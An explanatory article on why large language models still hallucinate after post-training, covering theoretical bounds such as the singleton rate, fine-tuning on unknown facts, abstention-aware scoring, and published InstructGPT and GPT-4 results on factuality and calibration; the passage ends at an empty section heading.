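# Why hallucinations persist after reinforcement learning from human feedback

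## What are hallucination, post-training and human feedback?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which, then uses what it learned to produce text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. One of their most persistent faults is hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact. These false statements are as fluent and specific as true ones, so readers have trouble catching them. Developers give the model a good deal of further training before the public uses it as an assistant, much of it based on people's judgements of which answers are better, but this training has not eliminated hallucination.

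In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 model answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. A Llama model from Meta answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so ChatGPT had the right university, but none of the chatbots had the right title or year. All three invented titles would look normal on a list of machine-learning dissertations. None of the chatbots searched the web, and any of them could have replied "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.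 Inviting a model to abstain does not always help. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The invented titles contradict facts about the world, but a hallucination can also contradict the prompt, the text that the user supplied. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The right answer is 1, which anyone can check from the question alone. Researchers call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and those that contradict the training data or outside reality extrinsic hallucinations. Extrinsic ones are harder to catch because the checker needs a source. Even a citation to a real document may not support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models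 still hallucinate far too often* describes tests from early 2026 in which models cited real documents for details that the documents do not contain.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the prompt, and treats factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data end in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but under this definition it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document places them, "Paris" is true of the world but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the prompt. The distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, since the Tokyo answer calls for newer data and an invented bookstore calls for abstention.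 However, the definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Most of the tests described below compare answers with a reference answer about the world, which suits the simpler definition of hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The developer shows the model an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probability to the word or word-fragment that comes next. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If it is given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both patterns occur in the collection.

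Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to a range of prompts, written by people or by another model. The mathematics is much the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is far smaller and more carefully chosen. The model mostly learns the form of a helpful reply. The method is limited because somebody must be able to produce a good answer for the model to imitate, and people often find it easier to recognise a better answer than to write one.

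Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train a language model. The developer has the model generate two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. The reward model is needed because reinforcement learning requires scores for far more answers than people could read. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small.

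Developers do not let the model chase this number freely. The quantity that the training maximises is, on average over prompts x and answers y,

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. Without it, the training tends to find strange answers that score well and that no rater would like.

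No step in this procedure checks an answer against the facts, so accuracy affects training only to the extent that raters noticed it when they chose and the reward model learned to imitate that part of their choices.

Several variants are now common. DPO (direct preference optimisation) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again with reference to the starting model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and makes those above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Correctness-reward training, which many papers call RLVR, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches the known solution or whether a program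 passes its tests.

### The score and the algorithm

In this pipeline, the score that an answer receives is separate from the algorithm (PPO, DPO, GRPO) that turns scores or comparisons into changes in the model. A developer can change one without changing the other.

If GRPO draws four answers to a hard question, one might be right, two wrong, and one "I don't know". Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the group's average is 0.25. The right answer scores above the average, so training makes it more probable. The abstention and the two wrong answers score equally far below it, so training pushes all three down equally. If a wrong answer instead scores −1 and abstention still scores 0, the average falls to −0.25. The abstention is then above average, and the same algorithm makes "I don't know" more probable.

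Scores also affect models in two ways. A score used as a training reward changes the model directly. A score on a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare finished models, has an indirect effect by influencing which model a company releases and what its researchers try next. "Evaluation signal" here means a score used in either way. The central dispute about why hallucinations persist is how much of the blame belongs to evaluation signals and how much to training algorithms. Kalai and colleagues put much of it on evaluation signals, because binary grading rewards guessing. If they are right, using a more powerful algorithm with the same scores will mostly produce a model that is better at guessing. If the fault lies in the algorithms, rewriting the benchmarks will reduce hallucinations less than hoped.

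### Counting errors

How large the problem looks depends on what one counts. Take a test on which each answer is correct, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. The hallucination rate, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it, is the number of errors divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly: when the model lacked the right answer, how often did it give a wrong one anyway? The net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, usually per 100 questions. (Their benchmark, a set of 6,000 questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also has a "partially correct" grade, which counts among the questions not answered correctly.)

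Consider two invented models that take the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong | 70 | 22 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 28% |
| Error rate | 70% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% (70 of 70) | 31% (22 of 72) |
| Net score | −40 | +6 |

Model A comes first on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, but Model B is much better on every other row of results. Model A gives two more right answers than Model B and 48 more wrong ones, so Model B scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 1/24 of the credit for a right one.

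The hallucination rate can also be misleading. A model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100%, far worse than Model B's, even though it would give its users fewer false answers. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that knows little can still have a low rate. In results published by Jackson and colleagues in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100.

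Net score penalizes errors, but a model can rank well on it by declining to answer. A program that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in that test, since only three scored above zero. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The measures can still move in different directions in more recent frontier models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, so its net score is slightly lower.

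Many of the experiments on hallucination use a test called SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A human annotator wrote each question and provided a supporting source, and a second annotator answered it independently. The question was kept only if the two answers matched. To make the test hard, annotators also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only when at least one was wrong. The researchers estimated from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the set is faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned successor with 1,000 questions.

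A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a reply names the right footballer but adds a wrong one with "I am not totally sure". The 2024 results include a real pair similar to Models A and B. GPT-4o had 38.2% correct, 60.8% incorrect and 1.0% not attempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 28.9% correct, 36.1% incorrect and 35.0% not attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the higher net score (correct minus incorrect), at −7.2 against −22.6.

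Wei and colleagues summarised each model by an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. GPT-4o still scored higher, 38.4 to 35.0. They acknowledge that a model can raise its F-score by guessing. One more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. Model B has an F-score of about 37%, so it would gain by giving every answer in which it had more than 19% confidence. Wei and colleagues consider it cleaner to subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, although this requires choosing the penalty.

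SimpleQA covers only short questions with one checkable answer. The paper introducing it left open whether good behaviour on these questions carries over to long replies with dozens of claims.

### Calibration

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some signal of how likely it is to be right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster informative. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

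Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. On multiple-choice questions, they can look at the probability the model assigns to each letter. Measured this way in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues tried two other approaches on SimpleQA. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it, though higher stated confidence was associated with higher accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of implicit confidence. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was roughly calibrated, meaning that an answer it gave in 60% of its attempts was right about 60% of the time. How often a model repeats an answer can therefore help researchers judge its reliability, even when its stated percentages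 are inaccurate.

A behaviourally calibrated model, in the sense of Kalai and colleagues, answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains when it is below. The threshold follows from the penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of p − L(1 − p) points, which is better than abstaining only when p exceeds t = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75%.

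A model can have one of these properties without the other. It might report its confidence accurately, say as "70%", and then answer regardless of the threshold, which would make it calibrated only in the forecaster's sense. Testers can audit behavioural calibration without extracting a probability from the model, by repeating the same questions at different thresholds and counting right and wrong answers. Behavioural calibration also looks more attainable than perfect knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain.

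## Where do falsehoods come from before anyone rates an answer?

A base model can produce falsehoods even if every document it learned from is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of writing a statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging looks easier, because a model that reliably writes true statements must be able to separate them from the false ones it could have written. A model that judges poorly must therefore write falsehoods too, and the proof gives a minimum rate at which it does so.

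The proof assumes error-free training text. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, explains why. Real text contains mistakes, and models that copy them should err more often. Assuming error-free text shows that these mistakes are not the only cause of hallucinations.

### Writing and judging

A finite set of plausible statements, such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29", consists of valid statements, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives weight only to statements in V. After pretraining, the base model has its own distribution p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that the next statement it generates is false.

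The judging task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid, uses a test set of both valid statements and errors. Each test item has a 50% chance of being a statement drawn from the training distribution and a 50% chance of being an error, with all errors equally likely. A judge that rejects everything is therefore wrong on half of the items.

A base model does not hand down verdicts, but it does assign a probability to every statement, and a cut-off turns those probabilities into verdicts. The proof uses 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. This is the probability that each false statement would receive from a model that spread all its probability evenly over the errors. A statement above the cut-off counts as accepted, and any other statement as rejected. If err_iiv is the share of wrong verdicts on the mixture, then

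err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements above the cut-off, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the gap between the set's total probability under the model and its total probability in the training text.

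The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the mixture. If δ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. There are only |V| true statements and each of those below the cut-off gets at most 1/|E|, so very little of that 20% can go to them, and the rest goes to errors.

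For example, in an invented town of 1,000 people, the training distribution mentions everyone's birthday equally often, but the training sample covers only 800 of them. The model gives probability 1/1,000 to each of the 800 true statements in the sample. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates, so each statement gets 1/365,000. There are 364,000 false statements, so the cut-off is 1/364,000, just above the probability of these guesses. The judge therefore rejects every statement about the 200 unseen people, including their true birthdays, and err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both put 80% of their probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because 20% of the model's statements are guesses and only one guess in 365 is right.

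Judging whether a stated birthday is correct is hard because no pattern links a name to a date. Language models seldom misspell because spelling has rules that they can learn from examples and apply to new words.

A model can also judge badly because it is poorly suited to the task, even when the necessary information is available. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it errs at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. They put the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K), which hide the individual letters, while the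 reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and counts correctly. Better models can remove these errors, but they cannot work out a stranger's birthday from text that never mentions it.

### The singleton rate

A developer cannot count the people whose birthdays are missing from the data as easily as in the invented town, but an estimator that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 gives a good approximation. It estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

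This works because a mention removed at random from the training sample is much like a new draw from the same source. The rest of the sample lacks that fact if and only if the fact appeared exactly once, so the share of mentions that are the only one of their fact approximates the chance that a new draw contains an unseen fact. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

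In the proof, the errors fall on people who are absent from the training data, not on the singletons. A model may memorise every birthday it has seen, including one that appears only in a single obituary. The singletons are used only to estimate how likely a question is to be about someone absent from the data. This estimate assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Users would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests if they mostly asked about celebrities, and more if they asked about their neighbours.

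The formal theorem covers questions with one correct answer chosen at random, plus the option of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, 2/m is about half a percentage point. The term with N allows for bad luck in sampling, and it can be large. With a singleton rate of 20%, no miscalibration and a million examples, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a hundred million examples the guarantee rises to about 18%. The rule of thumb that errors at least match the singleton rate therefore suits very large collections of facts.

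The same theorem shows that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. A learner that memorises what it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest reaches roughly that rate. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had shown the same in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for a simpler setting without questions. They note that their learner is neither efficient nor a good language model.

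Including "I don't know" in the training text does not remove the problem. In the theorem's setting, the text answers each question with some fixed probability and otherwise abstains. The calibrated learner in the proof copies that rate for every question, whether or not it has seen the answer, and guesses the rest of the time. How often it says "I don't know" therefore depends on how often the writers abstained and not on what it has learned.

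### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would be weak if δ were usually large. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because the pretraining loss falls whenever the model corrects this kind of miscalibration. The loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over training statements x, which penalises the model for giving those statements low probability.

Suppose the statements above the cut-off make up 80% of the training text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Multiply the probability of each of them by 1 + a, for some small number a, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss changes by

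log(1 + a · p̂(A)) − p(A) · log(1 + a)

At a = 0, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), here −0.1, so a small increase in a lowers the loss. The absolute value of the slope is δ. If δ is not zero, training can still improve the model with this simple adjustment, as long as the model is flexible enough to make it.

A small δ is little evidence of how much a model knows. If a model gave every statement the same probability, no statement would be above the cut-off and δ would be zero, but nearly everything the model wrote would be false. The argument also applies only to training that minimises this loss. Reinforcement learning maximises a different quantity, which is consistent with GPT-4 becoming less calibrated after that stage.

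### Is hallucination inevitable?

Since the bound subtracts δ, a model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo calculate that its δ is close to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. In the invented town, a model that only recited the 800 birthdays it had seen would also make no errors. It would put all its probability above the cut-off, compared with 80% in the text, and the resulting δ of 20% would cancel the bound.

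Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. To show that other language models can avoid it, they describe a very limited one that combines a question-answer database with a calculator. It answers stored questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make that stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a language model as a computable procedure and the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each input. They show that no such procedure can match every possible truth function, so each model must be wrong somewhere. They count an abstention as a mismatch unless it is the designated correct output. The theorem therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but leaves open whether a model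 can avoid false answers by declining some questions.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2025) shows that, for many collections of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range. A database with a calculator avoids invalid outputs but misses part of the valid range. The paper also shows that this trade-off disappears in its setting if the learner receives examples of invalid outputs as well. Pretraining text does not label such examples, but human feedback can supply them.

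Abandoning calibration does not help by itself, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) find that a model in Kalai and Vempala's 2023 setting is forced to hallucinate if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They assume that true statements are rare, with at most K of them in any possible world, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. If there are |U| unseen statements, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, so a model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With a thousand truths and a billion unseen statements, that is at least 99.9999%.

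They also show that collecting more data does not prevent falsehoods if the model still makes statements that are absent from its training data. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, because true ones are so rare, and a model that puts most of its probability on a single unseen statement has no grounds for picking the right one. A model can avoid falsehoods completely only by staying within its training data, for example by falling back on an "I don't know" that the data contain.

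This result depends heavily on the second assumption. The assumption suits birthdays, but a model that has learned addition can give the right sum for two numbers it has never seen together, so unseen sums are not equally likely to be true. The framework also does not include questions, and it defines a fact as anything the source of the data can produce. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on models that predict words from the one to six words before them, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false claims. Das and Srivastava describe hallucination as a result of innovation without feedback on meaning, and suggest that such feedback may reduce hallucination while innovation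 continues.

These results are compatible. A model that makes new claims about arbitrary facts, with no outside information and no option to abstain, will make false ones. The results don't rule out teaching the model to abstain in later training, and the practical question is whether that training does so.

### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether singletons and hallucinations rise together when an experimenter controls the data. They used film records with six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the share of records that appeared exactly once by repeating some records more than others. They then trained bigram models, which choose each entry from the previous one alone, on samples of 10,000 records and had each model generate another 10,000. They counted a generated record as a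 hallucination if it was not in the set of true records.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0% when no records were singletons to about 50% when all of them were. The theorem allows for fewer than one hallucination per singleton because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly, because the strength of the relationship varied with the type of model and the data. Some of the errors also come from the bigram design. When the model picks a director, the actor is no longer in its context, much as the "he" or "she" that began the sentence was outside the trigram model's context. Models that used more of the preceding context hallucinated less.

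They also made the models miscalibrated on purpose by giving extra weight to a small part of the training data while holding the singleton rate fixed. Giving extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the data, cut hallucination by half in some cases. This result supports the theorem's trade-off better than the first one does, because it changes calibration without changing the frequency of facts. The evidence still comes from very simple models. The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of the two people who proved the original theorem.

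### Imitating answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning is the first chance to teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but it can easily teach the model to make one up instead. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, argued this in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. Suppose a person writing example answers looks up a little-known scientist's birthday and includes it. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the example teaches it to state a fact it has learned. Otherwise, the example teaches it to produce a specific date it never learned. The example doesn't show that the writer looked the date up.

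A writer who does not know an answer may also make the opposite mistake and put "I don't know" where the model could have answered correctly, which teaches the model to withhold knowledge. Both mistakes happen because the writer cannot see what the model knows. Answers copied from a stronger model have the same problem, since the stronger model's knowledge differs from that of the model being trained. Schulman concluded that reinforcement learning should do better, because it scores the model's own attempts and can reward it for abstaining when it would have been wrong.

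His argument fits the account of pretraining well. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss, so it pushes the model to abstain as often as the example answers do. If nearly all of them are confident, the model learns to answer nearly all questions confidently, including those about people it has never read about.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-M each factual question many times, with different prompts, and sorted the questions by how reliably it answered correctly, from always to never. They labelled the facts it never got right "unknown". They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested the copies on questions outside those sets.

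The models learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Their test accuracy improved while they were learning mostly known examples. As they learned the unknown examples, they gave more wrong answers to questions they could previously have answered, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples learned. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of this damage. The most useful examples were facts that the models knew only some of the time. Training on facts that they always got right left them worse at retrieving the less certain ones.

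In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested how the treatment of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples affects a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. On multiple-choice questions, the less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's choices came to the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar training examples. When the researchers changed those training answers to "I don't know", the models tended to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar test questions. A model therefore seems to learn its default response to questions beyond its knowledge from a fairly small part of the fine-tuning data.

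Both experiments are from 2024 and used models that are now old. Later work supports the concern about new facts but suggests that novelty is only part of the explanation. In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' stored knowledge of the old ones.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, both older families of small language models, on up to 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job and employer. Because the people were invented, the models could not have known about them beforehand. Models made fewer false statements and had better recall when more of the biographies in their training set appeared several times. This suggests that novelty alone did not cause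 the hallucinations.

They also tried to reduce hallucination with extra repetition. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Recall stayed at about its level before the change, although the model without the extra repetition continued to improve. In the GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition early in training reduced it by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide, if either carries over to models of their size. Repetition may also lead a model to bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

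### Matching the examples to the model

If the trouble comes from a mismatch between the examples and the model's knowledge, developers can test the model first and write the examples to match. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) checks the pretrained model's answers to the training questions against the correct ones. The researchers add "I am sure" to the examples that the model got right and "I am unsure" to those that it got wrong, then fine-tune on the result. The labels can therefore differ between models. The fine-tuned model also expressed uncertainty on tasks outside the training set, which suggests that it was drawing on some general sign of its own ignorance and had not just memorised the hard questions.

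*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, describes a similar procedure. It cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They then sampled several answers from the model and used Llama 3 again to check them against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, they had the model write a refusal and used it as a training example. Because the passages came from the pretraining data, the check measures what the model retained from them, which can be much less than they contained.

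The two methods use different tests for whether a model knows an answer. R-Tuning's basic version relies on one answer per question, so a lucky guess can be labeled "I am sure". Llama 3's procedure samples several answers but uses refusals only for questions the model consistently gets wrong. A question it gets right one time in five may therefore receive no refusal, and a model that learns from such examples may keep answering at 20% confidence. That threshold would be sensible if a wrong answer did a quarter as much harm as a right one did good, but it is far too low for someone checking the dose of a medicine.

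## Does training on human feedback reduce hallucination, and how much is left?

A developer can measure how RLHF affects hallucination by saving a copy of one model after each stage of training and giving every copy the same test. Few such comparisons are public, and those from 2022 to 2024 have conflicting results. Today's leading models make far fewer errors on hard factual questions than those of a year ago, but the published scores do not show how much of the improvement came from human feedback.

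### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports hallucination rates on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained on both example answers and human rankings, and GPT-3 on neither, so the difference reflects their combined effect.

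OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, came with a table that separates the two. OpenAI combined the results for three sizes of model:

| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

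On closed-domain tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed about four-fifths of the made-up content, and RLHF then brought some of it back. The RLHF model's rate of 17.2% is a little lower than the paper's 21%, but either figure is more than double the rate of the model with supervised fine-tuning only.

Length may explain part of the difference, since a short summary has less room for invented details. Ouyang and colleagues suspected from their toxicity tests that the supervised model's answers might be very short or degenerate. On ordinary customer prompts, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its supervised counterpart about 73% of the time.

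The second row shows the opposite pattern. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the score, while RLHF roughly doubled it. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Human feedback may have helped here and not with summaries because a rater can often recognise a popular myth at a glance, but has to compare a summary with its source to find an invented detail.

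RLHF also seems to have made InstructGPT more likely to abstain when asked to. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were not certain, InstructGPT tended to do so instead of confidently stating a falsehood, and did this better than GPT-3. The researchers had told raters to reward expressions of uncertainty, and they suspected that this also taught the model to hedge unnecessarily. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. It also made things up while hedging. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that there was no clear answer, then attributed several theories about the benefits to unnamed experts.

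Neither row of the table covers facts like the birthdays and dissertation titles in the earlier examples. A closed-domain task supplies the facts in the prompt, and TruthfulQA's questions are about beliefs that many people have written about.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving factuality. Its most prominent result is that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, which the company designed to elicit errors. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because GPT-4 had a different base model and the versions of ChatGPT it was compared with had also been through RLHF.

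The TruthfulQA results are more informative because they include the GPT-4 base model. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did much better after RLHF, which agrees with the InstructGPT result. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could come from the model having seen the answers. The finished model still gave some of the wrong answers that the questions were designed to elicit. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins.

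Training on human feedback did not appear to change how much GPT-4 knew, but it made the model's probabilities match its accuracy less well. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average. To test calibration, OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability each model gave to options A, B, C and D. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted the share of each group that was correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal line that represents perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's points lay much further from it.

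The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 between the two plots. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more, so the gap grew from under one percentage point to more than seven. But the test contains no abstentions and no invented answers, so it does not show that RLHF made GPT-4 hallucinate more.

The damage may also be fairly shallow. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment called temperature largely corrected them on several tests. Temperature divides the model's raw scores for the options by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. With two options and the experiment's temperature of 2.5, a probability of 97% becomes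 about 80%, and the same option remains the most probable. If one adjustment works across tests, RLHF has exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information behind it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that temperature cannot repair.

This debate still relies heavily on the GPT-4 plots. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report for its claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It also cites newer work showing that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the chat format rather than the rewards.

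### Preference training on small open models

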